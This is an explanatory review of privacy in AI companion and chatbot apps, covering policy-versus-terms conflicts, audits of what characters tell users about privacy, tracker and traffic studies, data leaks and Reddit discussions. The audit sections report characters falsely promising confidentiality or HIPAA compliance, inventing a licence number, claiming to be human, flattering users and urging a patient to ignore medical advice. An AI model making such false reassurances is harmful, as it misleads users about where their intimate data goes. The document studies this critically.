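A company's privacy policy can conflict with its terms of service because the policy limits what the company does with data, while the terms give it permissions it might need later. Often the conflict also arises because the company wrote the two documents in different years. Zhan and colleagues found the sharpest conflict at Grok. Its privacy policy restricted how the operator used data, but its terms gave the operator a licence to share users' content for any purpose.

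They go further and argue that such perpetual licences nullify the training opt-outs, because turning training off achieves nothing if the operator already holds a permanent right to use a message. Their evidence is weaker than their wording suggests. The perpetual licence they quote is Replika's, and Replika had no opt-out to nullify. For Maoxiang and Zhumengdao, they mention broad licences without showing that these are perpetual. That leaves Grok as the real test. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) describes it as a general chatbot that also offers AI companions, so the same terms cover a request for a recipe and an intimate conversation with its companion Ani.

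Grok's operator, formerly xAI, now calls itself SpaceXSI. Under its *Terms of Service* (2026), last updated on 27 October, users grant the company an irrevocable, perpetual licence to use, publish and distribute what they write "for any purpose", including improving its products. The same terms let logged-in users select whether they want the company to use their content for product development and model training. xAI's *Terms of Service* (2025) already contained a similar licence.

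A literal reading favours Zhan and colleagues. The licence makes no exception for people who opt out, and the opt-out clause lets users express a choice but contains no explicit promise to respect it. SpaceXSI also refers users to its privacy policy for details, but states that the policy is not part of the terms.

The case against them seems stronger, at least for training. A licence permits a use without requiring it, and by offering the switch the company gives users good reason to believe that it will respect their choice. Courts commonly treat a specific clause as an exception to a general one, and tend to interpret unclear consumer contracts against the company that drafted them. Even with a licence to use the text, a company needs a legal basis under European law to use the personal data in it. In the United States, as King and colleagues note, the Federal Trade Commission can hold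 businesses to the data practices they publish. SpaceXSI could therefore face action for breaking its privacy policy even though the policy is not part of the contract.

The opt-out covers product development and training, but not the other uses that the licence permits, such as market research or publication. It also may not cover messages that the company used before the user opted out. Under xAI's *Privacy Policy* (2024), which newer versions have replaced, the company could collect feedback, such as a thumbs-up on a reply, even from people who had opted out.

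A user cannot withdraw the licence, which is irrevocable, but SpaceXSI can change the terms by posting a new version with a new date, and it treats continued use as acceptance. If it removed the training opt-out, it would still hold the licence. Deletion therefore protects a user better than the training switch does, because the licence is of little use once SpaceXSI no longer has the text. SpaceXSI queues deleted content and private chats for removal, which may take 30 days. Deletion cannot recall copies that others already hold or undo past training.

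### Contradictions inside one document

An operator can also contradict itself within a single policy. *Privacy Washing* (Brackin, 2026) looked for promises that the same policy undermines elsewhere, such as "we do not sell your personal information" followed by a description of sharing identifiers with advertising partners. Both statements may be technically true, because "sell" can have a narrow meaning. The Federal Trade Commission's "net impression" standard applies to such cases because its test is whether the overall impression misleads people, regardless of intent.

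Brackin used three AI models to extract statements from each policy, then used software to pair promises with practices that might contradict them. A panel of three AI models voted on whether the remaining pairs were contradictions. The panel found at least one contradiction at 15 of 123 companies with policies from 2026 (12.2%) and at 42 of 115 companies with policies from 2015 (36.5%). Brackin filtered the two sets differently, so the drop does not show that policies have improved. A second run with other models gave 13.0% for the 2026 set, and 20.3% once Brackin removed one of the filters. No human expert checked the results, so some of the contradictions may be false alarms.

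An earlier program, PolicyLint, looked only for logical contradictions and found them in 14.2% of 11,430 Android app policies. Neither project focused on companion apps, so these figures show that the problem is common but don't give a rate for companion apps.

Brackin's method compares statements within one policy, so it would miss promises that an operator makes elsewhere. Luka promises in Replika's App Store listing, "Your conversations are private and not shared with any third parties," but its privacy policy allows it to send conversation data to outside AI companies. The policy calls these companies "third-party AI model providers," though Luka might reply that contractors working on its behalf are not third parties, a distinction that European data protection law makes. The promise fits the early 2023 policy better, at least for text messages, so it may be left over from then. People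 deciding whether to install the app see the promise on the store page but learn about the model providers only if they open the policy.

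## What does the companion say when a user asks about privacy?

A user who never opens the privacy policy can still ask the character whether it will tell anyone, whether it keeps their photos, or whether the company can read the conversation. The character will answer in a voice the user already trusts, and researchers have begun to check such answers against what the operators publish.

Ragab, Mannan and Youssef (2024) audited 19 "AI girlfriend" apps in *Trust Me Over My Privacy Policy*, a paper for a workshop of the IEEE European Symposium on Security and Privacy. Zhan and colleagues cite it as earlier work on privacy discrepancies. As the title suggests, the character asks users to trust it about privacy, although the operator has already set the terms in a written policy, and they are often quite different.

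### Questioning the AI boyfriends

In *Let's Get Back to Flirting*, a poster from Tufts University, Mishevska, Cebe and Rehayee repeated the audit on "AI boyfriend" apps because earlier audits had concentrated on AI girlfriends. They found 21 apps through store and web searches and evaluated 15. Using throwaway accounts, they asked the character in each app the same 16 questions. The questions covered the personal data the app collected, location tracking, how long chats were kept, stored images and audio, training and marketing, sharing with other companies, security, deletion, and the user's right to opt out or see the data. They compared the first reply to each question with the operator's policy and labelled it a match, a partial match or a mismatch.

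All 15 apps gave some replies that contradicted their own privacy policies. On average, 11 of an app's 16 replies did so. The rate varied between apps, with no clear link to an app's size or how long it had been on the market. To check a reply, a user would have had to work through a policy that the researchers scored as difficult to read.

The rate was higher than Ragab and colleagues found for AI girlfriends, particularly on personal data and security. This may be partly due to how the apps script male characters, which interested Mishevska and colleagues. The comparison can't establish this because different people judged different apps at different times, and operators change both their models and their policies.

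The wording of the replies is more revealing than the rate. Mishevska and colleagues sorted them into four recurring patterns:

- **Devotion** turns the data practice into intimacy ("It's just you and me"), even where the policy disclosed sharing.
- **Dominance** presents storage as protection ("I keep your secrets safe").
- **Flirtation** makes light of the question ("Baby, don't worry about that").
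- **Redirection** drops the subject altogether, as in the line that gave the poster its title.

These patterns mislead in different ways. "It's just you and me" is false if the operator shares data with other companies. "Let's get back to flirting" makes no claim about data, but the user learns only that asking spoils the mood.

### What counts as a contradiction?

Whether an answer was false or evasive affects how to read the 69%. The audit had three labels, none of them for a character that refused to answer, so any evasion must have gone into one of the three, probably mismatch.

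Partial answers raise a similar problem. Suppose a character replies, "I remember our chats so I can know you better," and the operator's policy allows it to store chats for that purpose and also to train on them. The reply is true but omits the training, which a worried user would most want to know about. If a hypothetical app's character gives 11 mismatches, 2 partial matches and 3 matches, its discrepancy rate depends on how the researcher counts the partial matches.

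| Treatment of the two partial answers | Calculation | Discrepancy rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as acceptable | 11 / 16 | 69% |
| Count each as half a discrepancy | 12 / 16 | 75% |
| Leave them out | 11 / 14 | 79% |
| Count them as discrepancies | 13 / 16 | 81% |

The same 16 replies produce rates 12 points apart. Mishevska and colleagues write that the replies "contradicted" the policies, which suggests they used the strictest treatment, in the first row. If their 11 included, say, two partial answers, only 9 of the 16 replies (56%) would be outright contradictions. If three of the invented app's 11 mismatches were changes of subject, only 8 of its replies, or half, would be false statements. On any of these readings, an app like this one misinforms or fails to inform its users at least half the time.

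The policy can also be unclear. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), a review of companion apps including Replika, Linky and Nomi, found it ambiguous whether operators could use conversations to train AI models. Zhan and colleagues also read Nomi's documents and concluded that its operator could. If a Nomi character told a user that nobody would train on her messages, a researcher who agreed with Zhan and colleagues would score a mismatch, while one who agreed with the review might reasonably hesitate. Vague policies therefore make characters look more accurate than they are, because almost any answer is compatible with them.

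The rate also weights all 16 questions equally. A character that wrongly denies tracking a user's location counts the same as one that wrongly denies sharing the user's chats, though some users would care far more about one than the other. Claims that overstate the risk also count as mismatches. One example is a character saying that the company reads every message when it reads only a few, although a user who believed this would probably be more careful.

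### What a first reply can show

Recording only the first reply is a sensible way to imitate a user who asks once and moves on. It also treats all apps alike, since a researcher who asks follow-up questions may push one character harder than another.

A language model's word choice is partly random, so the same question can get a different answer each time. If all 15 characters had the same 69% chance of contradicting the policy on each of their 16 questions, luck alone would spread most of their scores between about 7 and 15 mismatches. Some of the variation between apps may therefore be due to chance, and ranking them would be unsafe. The average is steadier because it rests on about 240 replies, with a chance error of about six percentage points either way.

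A first reply in a new account also comes from a character that has no information about the user. Real users may ask after months, when they are about to send something. The woman in Ma and colleagues' interviews who sent her AI partner a photo after it reassured her had asked at such a moment. Neither kind of test has asked the same character the same questions over time, so it is unknown whether characters' answers become more or less accurate as a relationship goes on.

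A first reply also doesn't show whether the character would correct itself when pressed. Asking "Are you sure? What does the privacy policy allow?" might prompt the model to stop role-playing and refer the user to the policy, or it might produce a second promise. If testers had asked three follow-up questions, they could have distinguished characters that give way easily from those that insist, which are much more dangerous to users.

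### Five therapists and a promise

In *No license required*, a report for the consumer groups U.S. PIRG Education Fund and Consumer Federation of America, Hengesbach and Winters (2026) used longer conversations to test five of the most-used therapist and psychiatrist characters on Character.AI. Users had created all five, and each had between 1.3 and 7.3 million recorded interactions. One researcher played the same invented patient throughout, an adult with anxiety and depression who was unhappy on Prozac, and exchanged roughly 100 to 200 messages with each character on the app's default model.

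The researcher asked each of the five characters, "Are you going to share what I'm telling you?" All promised confidentiality. One replied that whatever the user shared "stays just between you and me" and called this a promise. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia have since quoted that reply in Character.AI's bankruptcy case.

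Character.AI's documents gave the company the right to "distribute" and "commercialize" what users submit, and Hengesbach and Winters found no apparent way to opt out of training. The companion's promises of privacy were false in the sense that matters to a patient, because a conversation does not stay between two parties if the company keeps the transcript and may reuse it.

The five-out-of-five result doesn't show how the platform's characters behave in general. Confidentiality is part of a therapist's role, so therapist characters were the most likely to promise it, and a football coach character might not have. The two groups also campaign for tighter rules, and they present the test as an illustration, not a survey of the platform. Still, a false answer from a therapist character is particularly harmful, because people tell therapists things they tell nobody else.

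*In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025), a complaint filed by the Consumer Federation of America and 21 other organisations, describes the same behaviour on Meta's platform. Testers questioned a character called "Therapyy" in Meta's AI Studio, and it replied that their discussions were completely confidential and "HIPAA compliant". HIPAA, the American health privacy law, binds doctors, hospitals and insurers and does not protect a chat with a character on Instagram. Hengesbach and Winters report that since December 2025 Meta has used what people tell its chatbots to choose the adverts they see.

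ChatGPT, tested for the same complaint, neither claimed to have a licence nor promised confidentiality. This was a single transcript, but it shows that a language model doesn't have to do either.

### Where the answers come from

The way a character produces its replies is enough to explain them without an instruction from the operator to lie, and neither the audits nor the consumer groups' tests found one.

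When a user asks, "Do you keep my photos?", the language model generates words likely to follow the character's description, the recent conversation and the question. Those inputs normally include nothing about the operator's servers, its contracts with other companies or how long it stores images, and the model can't look these up unless the operator provides a way. Without that access, a reply such as "I won't store it" is not evidence of whether a copy of the photo exists.

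However, the model has learned how people talk from novels, scripts and forum posts, which contain many scenes in which a lover or friend swears to keep a secret and very few in which he explains how long data is kept. For a character described as a devoted boyfriend, "It's just you and me" is therefore a more likely reply than an explanation of data retention. The therapist characters' replies show the same pattern in more detail. The psychiatrist character on Character.AI, whose promise included a stage direction about setting aside a notebook, made an exception for a risk of harm to the user or others. The therapist character in the complaint made one for a subpoena, a legal order to hand over evidence. These are the limits a human clinician would mention, and the characters reproduced them accurately even though they are not clinicians.

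Companies also adjust their models after training so that people like the replies. Hengesbach and Winters found sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree with their users, in all five characters. Someone who asks whether a conversation is private usually hopes to hear that it is, so reassurance is the agreeable reply as well as the one that fits the role.

The length of the conversation may matter too. Hengesbach and Winters quote the head of Anthropic's "AI psychiatry" team, who told TechCrunch that, as conversations grow, "what is natural is swayed by what's already been said". In their own test, the first therapist character initially urged the patient to talk to a doctor before changing any medication. Later it offered a plan for cutting the dose, and eventually it told the patient to "forget the professional advice for a moment". If privacy answers change in the same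 way, a character that has promised devotion for three months would be less likely to mention the company's contractors than one on its first day. The medication replies make this plausible, but nobody has tested it for privacy.

Some models may have seen the operator's privacy policy during training, since policies are public web pages, but what they learned may be out of date. Luka, which operates Replika, changed its policy after 2023 and now sends conversations to outside AI companies. A model that had memorised the old version could therefore give users a wrong answer.

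One of the complaint's experiments suggests that a character's description alone may not solve the problem. The testers created a "Trauma therapist" on Character.AI and specified that it was unlicensed. When asked about its licence, the character claimed to have one in North Carolina and gave a number, 5255, which the testers could not find in the state's register. Despite the description, the model gave an answer more typical of a therapist. An operator has more control than a creator because it chooses the model and can train it, test it or have fixed text appear when a user asks about data.

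### "Are you human?"

Some characters also falsely claim to be human. In November 2026, Phillips, writing in *The Ticker Tape*, asked characters on several apps whether they were human. Pi, a general companion chatbot, said it was an AI. On Character.AI, a time-travelling character said she was human, as did an Oscar Wilde character, who cited his appetite for better champagne as evidence. A Kindroid character said it was mostly human and had been born that way. A Nomi character said it "definitely" thought it was human, but later said it could not tell her whether it was an AI.

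On Nastia, one character admitted that it wasn't quite human, while another, asked the same question, claimed to be "fully flesh and blood". The results of an audit that tests only one character per app may therefore partly reflect which character it tested, rather than the app as a whole.

Phillips, a law scholar, published only a handful of exchanges, which cannot show how often each answer occurs, but they help explain the replies about privacy. A chatbot can say whether it is human without knowing any company policy or technical secret, and its training data must include many texts that explain what chatbots are. If playing a role can keep it from answering even that question correctly, it is unlikely to describe data sharing accurately.

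A companion does more damage when it misdescribes what happens on the operator's servers than when it claims to be human. Chiu and Foote found that users mostly know they are writing to a program, so a claim to be human may amuse them or become part of the game. Users don't have similar knowledge of the operator's servers, and nothing in their ordinary experience corrects a false description.

### Who answers for the promise?

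A user can't sue a character over a privacy promise, and on Character.AI the person who created the character is hardly a better target. Creators fill in little more than a name, tagline, description and greeting, and the supposedly unlicensed trauma therapist shows how little control they have over the rest of the character. That leaves the operator, which runs the model and holds the data the promise is about.

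American operators might invoke Section 230, a law that protects online services from liability for content that others provide. The Consumer Federation of America argues that it doesn't apply, because the model generates the replies and the company created the model. That seems right for replies the model generates during a chat. A confidentiality promise that a character's creator typed into the greeting would be a harder case, because a user would have written it.

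The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, and it replied that travellers could apply for the reduced fare after buying a ticket. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow this. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's statements and that the correct information was on its website. The tribunal rejected both arguments because the chatbot was part of the website and customers had no reason to know that one part was more reliable than another. It awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

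An operator that replied "she could have read our privacy policy" would be making much the same argument that Air Canada lost. But the ruling doesn't fit a privacy promise exactly. Air Canada's chatbot existed to give customers information, while a companion exists to keep them company. Moffatt could also show how much money he lost by relying on the answer. The woman who sent her photo relied on her AI partner's answer just as plainly, but she would find it hard to put a price on what she lost. And a small-claims tribunal's decision doesn't bind other judges in Canada or courts elsewhere.

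Deception law avoids the problem of proving a loss. The Federal Trade Commission treats a company's statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices, and American states have similar laws. A character's promise of confidentiality appears to meet this standard, because people rely partly on it when deciding what to disclose. Consumer Federation of America asked the commission and every state's attorney general and licensing boards to investigate on this basis. It listed false assertions of confidentiality separately from false claims to hold a licence.

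The operators' best defence is that everybody knows the characters are fictional. Character.AI instructs users, in a notice under the text box, to "treat everything it says as fiction". This is a good defence for much of what happens on the platform. Users don't need legal protection from an Oscar Wilde character's claim to be alive, and a knight's vow in the middle of a story to guard a secret with his life is not a statement about how the app handles data.

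Character.AI's notice that users should treat what a character says as fiction works less well when a user steps outside the story. Somebody who asks whether her therapist character will share what she tells it is asking about the real world, and only the character replies. The notice doesn't mention data, and Hengesbach and Winters write that promises of confidentiality made above it would be "at best confusing" for users. Taken literally, it would also require users to treat a truthful answer about privacy as fiction. Character.AI's other notice, that a therapist character is not a licensed professional, disappears once the conversation is under way, and the page for one of the five characters in the consumer groups' test described it as a licensed therapist.

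Replika's operator could hardly rely on the defence. It advertises a friend rather than a cast of fictional characters, and it tells customers in its App Store listing that their conversations are private. If a Replika says the same in a chat, a reasonable customer would have little reason to take it as make-believe.

Courts have not yet settled how far an operator is liable for what its characters say. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a lawsuit over the death of a 14-year-old Character.AI user to proceed. She said she was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage, a narrower position than Consumer Federation of America's reading that free-speech rights don't apply to such output. Jones reports that the parties settled and the case was dismissed in October 2026. NPR's *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI over claims chatbot posed as doctor* (2026)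 describes a later suit based on the state's medical licensing rules. According to PhillyVoice's *An AI chatbot posed as a licensed mental health provider* (2026), one of the characters named in the complaint, a psychiatrist, gave out a fake state licence number. A win for Pennsylvania would make an operator liable for a character's false claim about its qualifications, but a false claim about where the user's words go would still require a separate case.

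## Do the apps do what their policies say?

A user who reads the privacy policy and ignores the character's reassurances is still misinformed if the app doesn't follow the policy. Researchers outside the company can partly check whether it does. They install the app on a phone they control and route its traffic through a program that decrypts and records each request, so they can see which companies received data and often what it contained. Some also search the app's code for third-party trackers or examine the files it leaves on the phone. In a walkthrough, a researcher opens an account, follows a fixed script and records the screen to document what the app asks for. Researchers can then compare the results with the policy.

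None of these methods can show what happens on the operator's servers. Nobody outside Luka can check whether it anonymises messages before training on them, or which employees have opened a chat.

### What a tracker count can prove

In February 2024 the Mozilla Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns on online privacy, reviewed 11 romantic chatbots and put a warning label on every one. It could confirm that only one met its minimum security standards. Five accepted weak passwords such as "1", and six did not promise all users a right to delete their data. The terms of one app, Romantic AI, included the line "communication via the chatbot belongs to software".

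Mozilla also ran the apps and detected an average of 2,663 trackers per minute. Most of the trackers came from Romantic AI, which had 24,354 in one minute. The next highest was EVA AI, with 955, and without Romantic AI the average falls to roughly 490.

Mozilla's tracker figures cannot be counts of separate companies. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2027) recorded the traffic of 25 popular chatbot websites and found 153 tracker domains in total. Mozilla presumably counted repeated contacts, about 400 a second for Romantic AI. By that measure, an app that constantly reports to one analytics firm scores worse than an app that reports once to each of fifty advertisers.

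The count measures how often an app contacts trackers, not what data it sends them or whether its operator has broken a promise. EVA AI had the second-highest count but was the only app Mozilla did not mark down for how its operator used personal data. The other ten operators either said they might sell or share data, or wrote too little for Mozilla to rule it out. An app whose policy allows sharing data with advertisers can be expected to contact trackers.

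Finding a discrepancy requires checking each tracker against the policy. *On the Security and Privacy of AI-based Mobile Health Chatbots* (2025) reports such a check on 16 health apps, which are related to companion apps. Fifteen contained trackers, and the researchers found more of them in the code than the policies disclosed. One operator declared Google Analytics, but the researchers could not find it in the app.

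### What 30 companion apps asked for

Brigham and colleagues used walkthroughs to examine 30 of the 489 companion apps they had identified. They took the ten with the most reviews, ten at random from the rest of the top tenth, and ten from the remaining apps. In December 2025 one researcher signed up for each, explored its menus, sent nine scripted messages such as "im depressed", and then tried to delete the chats, the characters and the account.

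At sign-up, 23 of the apps asked for more than name and age. Seven asked about sexual or romantic interests, and BALA AI's options included "forbidden love" and "domination". Apple requires operators to declare what they collect, and its "sensitive info" category includes sexual orientation. Only one of the apps that asked about orientation or interests declared collecting such data. Operators could argue that an interest in forbidden love is not a sexual orientation, but this is still the study's best evidence of a mismatch because the questions were visible on screen.

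The number of data types an app declares does not reliably show how it behaves. Character.AI declared 18 types in Apple's store, the most in the sample, but an operator that declares everything will look worse by this count than one that omits some.

Some apps also ask for information that their own documents tell users to withhold. Eleven operators' policies warned users against putting personal information in chats, though some of these warnings covered only information users did not want processed. Tolan's operator describes its characters as friends and forbids users to submit personal data to them. Linky's operator paid users in-app currency for uploading photos and giving their height, weight and occupation. *Playing Games with My Heart* reports that Replika's sign-up in November 2025 included a long survey that covered mental health. A year later, the policy of Replika's operator,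 Luka, tells users not to share health information.

Other features encourage people to stay and keep talking. Twelve of the 30 apps had levels to climb, some for "intimacy" with the character, and Anna AI Sweetheart gave users one "gem" for every five minutes in the app. Two apps displayed a plea from the character when the researcher tried to leave a chat. A Replika user who tries to delete her account sees her character with its arms crossed and the words "Is this the end?" *Playing Games with My Heart*, a walkthrough of five popular apps, found that Linky suggested switching off a VPN, a tool that hides a user's location. The researchers also thought that some entries in a Replika character's "diary" seemed designed to draw out more personal disclosures.

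These features increase the amount of information a privacy policy covers and make the right to delete that information harder to use, but they don't necessarily breach the policy.

### Recording the companion apps' traffic

Brigham and colleagues did not record network traffic, so they could not tell where the answers went. Comeaux, Spinosa and colleagues (2026), in *Ex Machina*, ran six companion apps on a simulated Android phone with its security restrictions removed, captured the apps' network traffic and copied their files. They then deleted messages and accounts and checked what remained.

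| App | Data they saw the app send | What remained after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Replika | Data to Facebook, AppsFlyer, Adjust and Amplitude | Whole conversations, in crash logs on the phone |
| Kindroid | Tracking data to TikTok, Facebook and others | No recoverable chats |
| Character.AI | City, postcode and coordinates alongside conversations | No deleted messages in the server's replies; backups unknown |
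| Linky | GPS location to Google's advertising service | The original chat, because "clearing" it only started a new one |
| Persona and Fantasy | Up to 41 measures of behaviour, through an advertising company's code | Deleted chats, in a database log on the phone |

Replika's results fit Luka's policy better than the table might suggest. Luka acknowledges Meta and AppsFlyer as advertising partners and promises not to give them conversations. Comeaux and colleagues reported that Replika stored usage statistics and advertising identifiers and sent data to trackers, but did not report any conversation text going to the trackers. This is consistent with the promise but doesn't prove it, because a recording made on the phone would miss any data Luka passed on from its own servers.

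The leftover chats in Replika's crash logs were on the user's own phone, so they aren't evidence that Luka kept its copy. Recovering them takes the kind of access a police laboratory has. They matter most to someone hiding a conversation from anyone who could get hold of the phone. Linky's result is harder to excuse, because a user who clears a chat reasonably assumes it is gone, and the researchers found no way to delete an account inside the app.

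The researchers did not systematically compare their findings with the operators' policies, and they tested only Android versions. Two of the six apps, Persona and Fantasy, turned out to be nearly the same product under different names, so the sample contains fewer than six independent cases.

### Conversation text reaching other companies

The strongest evidence that users' words reach outsiders comes from general chatbots, whose traffic three separate teams recorded.

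In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) typed the test message "pregnancy test near me" into 20 chatbot websites. Seventeen of the sites shared some information with at least one outside company. Three of them, Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, sent the question and part of the answer in readable form to Microsoft Clarity, which records what appears on a visitor's screen so that developers can replay the visit.

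Bekos and colleagues tested 42 sites in May 2026 and found that 21 sent conversation titles to trackers and nine sent the user's exact words. They explain that chatbot sites usually give each conversation its own page, and many generate the page's title from the user's message. Tracking code written for shops and newspapers reads page titles such as "Men's Running Shoes", so on a chatbot site it may collect a summary of what the user has just confided.

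The researchers examined nine of the leaking sites more closely, and all nine sent out titles when the user returned to an earlier chat. Jazlan and colleagues stopped recording after one reply, so they would have missed these transfers. The sites often sent out email addresses too. Among the 25 general chatbots, 13 leaked titles or prompts, and on eight of these a single company received both the conversation data and the user's email address.

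Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues found in *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker* that six of nine chatbot websites, but only three of eight Android apps, disclosed conversation links, titles, prompts or screenshots. Some of the links opened for anyone who had them, so a tracker that received one could have read the whole conversation.

Their institute, IMDEA Networks, had published earlier findings on four chatbots in *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think* (2026). In *LeakyLM*, the blogger ndurner objected that the institute had framed its disclosure more dramatically than its evidence allowed, and quoted its admission that it had no evidence of trackers reading conversations. The objection is sound on whether trackers read conversations, but a privacy policy describes who receives data, and that description can be wrong even if the recipient never reads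 the data.

SeaArt, Genspark and ChatOn each named some outside companies in their policies but left out Clarity. Eight of the 20 policies that Jazlan and colleagues read named only categories of recipient. A category such as "analytics providers" arguably covers Clarity, so these policies are incomplete rather than false.

Bekos and colleagues found a more serious conflict on several sites. The operators wrote that they did not sell or share user data for targeted advertising, but advertising and analytics trackers on their sites were collecting conversation data. This doesn't prove that anyone used the data to choose adverts. The operators may not have realised what the trackers were collecting, since their policies described the trackers as recording page views and clicks.

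### How much of this applies to companions?

Some of this evidence applies directly, because the samples included sites where people talk to characters. On Character.AI and PolyBuzz, trackers received the character's name, which is in the page title, but not the messages. The name alone can be revealing if the character is a therapist or a dominatrix. Character.AI sent the name to Meta and the user's email address to Google, while PolyBuzz sent both to Google. On SeaArt, Clarity received several sentences of role-play.

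The worst case was iAsk's companion mode, which offers emotional support. Of the seven health and wellbeing services that Bekos and colleagues tested, only this one leaked conversation data. It sent conversation titles, the user's exact words and an email address to Google. The test messages for these services described anxiety and an interest in medication.

People with an AI partner on ChatGPT or Grok were also affected, because both sites sent chat titles to trackers. Bekos and colleagues confirmed that both sites have since removed the trackers.

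The evidence is weaker for companion phone apps because two of the three teams tested only websites. Phone apps don't have web page titles for a tracker to read, which may be why Oliveira and colleagues found fewer disclosures on Android. Comeaux and colleagues, who tested companion apps on a phone, reported location, identifiers and behaviour going to advertising and analytics companies, but not conversations. The safest reading is that companion apps commonly share data about users' activity, and that some companion websites have also shared parts of what users wrote. None of these teams has recorded the traffic of a large sample of companion apps and checked every recipient against the policies.

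### When the chats themselves get out

Conversations can also leave an operator through a sale or poor security. Bradbury (2026) reports in *Private chats could be part of this AI company's bankruptcy sale* that Character.AI's adult chats will be sold if a court approves the company's buyer.

The largest documented exposure of companion chats involved two apps, Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat. On 28 August 2025, researchers at the news site Cybernews found an unprotected server belonging to the apps' developer, Imagime Interactive of Hong Kong, according to Teiss' *AI girlfriend apps expose millions of private chats and images*. The server was streaming conversations as they happened, with links to users' photos. Fox News reported a total of more than 43 million messages and over 600,000 images and videos. Malwarebytes' *Millions of (very) private chats exposed by two AI companion apps* (2025)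 explains that these came from more than 400,000 users and that anyone who knew how to look for unprotected services could have found them. The security company had reported on AI girlfriends exposing secrets before.

User data from MyLovely.AI, an AI girlfriend app that also generates sexual images, reached people who meant to use it. Malwarebytes' *NSFW app leak exposes 70,000 prompts linked to individual users* (2026) reports that somebody posted a database covering 106,362 registered users on a dark web forum in April 2026. The database linked email addresses to the exact wording of people's requests for sexual images.

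A general chatbot app, Chat & Ask AI, had a larger exposure. In January 2026, 404 Media reported that a security researcher had been able to access 300 million messages from more than 25 million of its users. The app's database on Firebase, a Google service that many apps use for storage, was misconfigured. Some users had asked the app how to kill themselves painlessly.

Similar weaknesses exist in companion apps that have had no reported leak. Oversecured's *That AI You Confide in May Be an Open Book* (2026) describes one app whose published code contained the developer's private key to its Google cloud account, and another that let any other app on the phone insert code into the chat. Oversecured sells mobile app security, so it gains from alarming findings, but developers can check for flaws like these.

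Suppliers can expose conversations too. In October 2026 Cybernews found 17.6 million exposed files at 302.ai, a service that gives customers access to many companies' AI models. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that the files included more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information, and support logs for sex dolls, though nobody confirmed malicious access. An operator that gets its models through such a service could expose its users' chats even if its own servers are secure.

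## How do users find out about the contradiction, and what happens to their trust?

Few users record an app's network traffic or find an unprotected server. They more often notice the operator because of something in the app itself, such as a request for a passport, a notice about new terms, or a character that remembers something they wanted it to forget. Some then discuss this on Reddit, where people usually post under made-up names in public forums called subreddits. Azam and colleagues studied a year of these discussions.

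The researchers began with 21 companion apps that Mozilla and others had already examined for privacy. They then searched Google for more apps and for users' forums, including unofficial ones with words like "refugees" or "lovers" in their names. Dropping small, inactive and unrelated forums left 79 subreddits. They searched these for terms such as "privacy", "policy", "trackers", "logs" and "delete account", and retrieved 2,909 posts made between 7 November 2024 and 7 November 2025. They used a random sample of 100 posts to develop labels for the different worries, plus labels for unrelated and removed posts. ChatGPT helped with the labelling, and a researcher checked by hand whether each post was relevant. They then summarised the posts under each label and merged the labels into four patterns, according to when in a user's time with an app the worry mattered most.

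The keyword search favors worried users because it misses people who are content or who never think about privacy. People who post about an app on Reddit are also probably more enthusiastic about it than most users. Azam and colleagues don't report how many posts fit each pattern, so their paper can show what makes people notice the operator but not how often that happens. It also can't show whether the posters were right. Azam and colleagues treat the posts as evidence of how people interpret the apps, and they removed the apps' names from the quotations, so readers can't compare a complaint with the operator's policy.

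### Four ways of noticing the operator

Some users become aware of the company behind the companion before they have confided anything. Azam and colleagues call this pattern "disproportionate entry requirements", and many cases involve age checks. One user asked whether they would have to hand over personal information "just to talk to imaginary characters". Another warned that a leaked passport is hard to replace, and a third pointed out that an operator's "non-invasive" tools included a facial scan. Operators have a serious reason to check ages, since minors use these apps too, but a check also turns a game or a friendship into a transaction with a company that knows the user's legal name. Another user, who had admired the operator's record on privacy, raised the same objection to a request for email access, feeling that a companion had no need to see everything in an inbox.

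The second pattern, "intensified sensitivity in intimate use", appears once people regard their chats much like a diary. A policy change can then shock them. One user cancelled a subscription and deleted everything after concluding that the operator would train its AI on role-play chats, objecting, "that's MY story". Zhan and colleagues found that operators often reserve this right from the start. A policy notice may therefore alert users to a permission they granted long before. Another user wanted to know which staff could read conversations, and what would protect a user who later went to work for the company.

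Azam and colleagues describe unwanted memories as part of the same pattern. One user had asked a character to stop adding memories, but found that it had saved notes about their social anxiety and a traumatic experience. The user suggested deleting everything, including the chats, and trying to "rewind the tape". The character "didn't show much empathy", and the user deleted the account.

"Interpretive uncertainty and perceived surveillance" covers signals that users can't reconcile. In one app, a bot had a fully shaded privacy shield, but according to the privacy notice, bots that ran on other companies' models should have had a half-shaded one. A user who didn't want their chats to train anything asked whether something had changed. The screen would look the same whether the operator had switched models or forgotten to update the notice, or the user had misread it. Another user was frightened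 when an app guessed that they lived in Germany. A third had read the terms and called the clause that lets users keep ownership of their content "a hollow promise", because the licence gave away every other right. Azam and colleagues conclude that users rarely separate training, moderation and personalisation, and instead have a general sense of being watched. Some of the resulting suspicions are probably wrong, but it is hard for users to tell which from contradictory signals.

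The last pattern, "irreversibility, persistence, and user burden", concerns people who want to withdraw. One user cleared a bot's chat history, switched off its away messages and archived the chat, but the bot still sent notifications most days to restart the conversation. The user knew the controls hadn't ended the conversation but couldn't tell whether the operator still had the text.

### Trust in the character and trust in the operator

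Users can lose confidence in an operator without feeling differently about the character. Chiu and Foote's interviewees typically trusted the companion but doubted the company, and one said that "the company behind it" concerned them more than the technology. Ma and colleagues' interviewees also trusted their AI partners and worried mainly about platforms and moderators.

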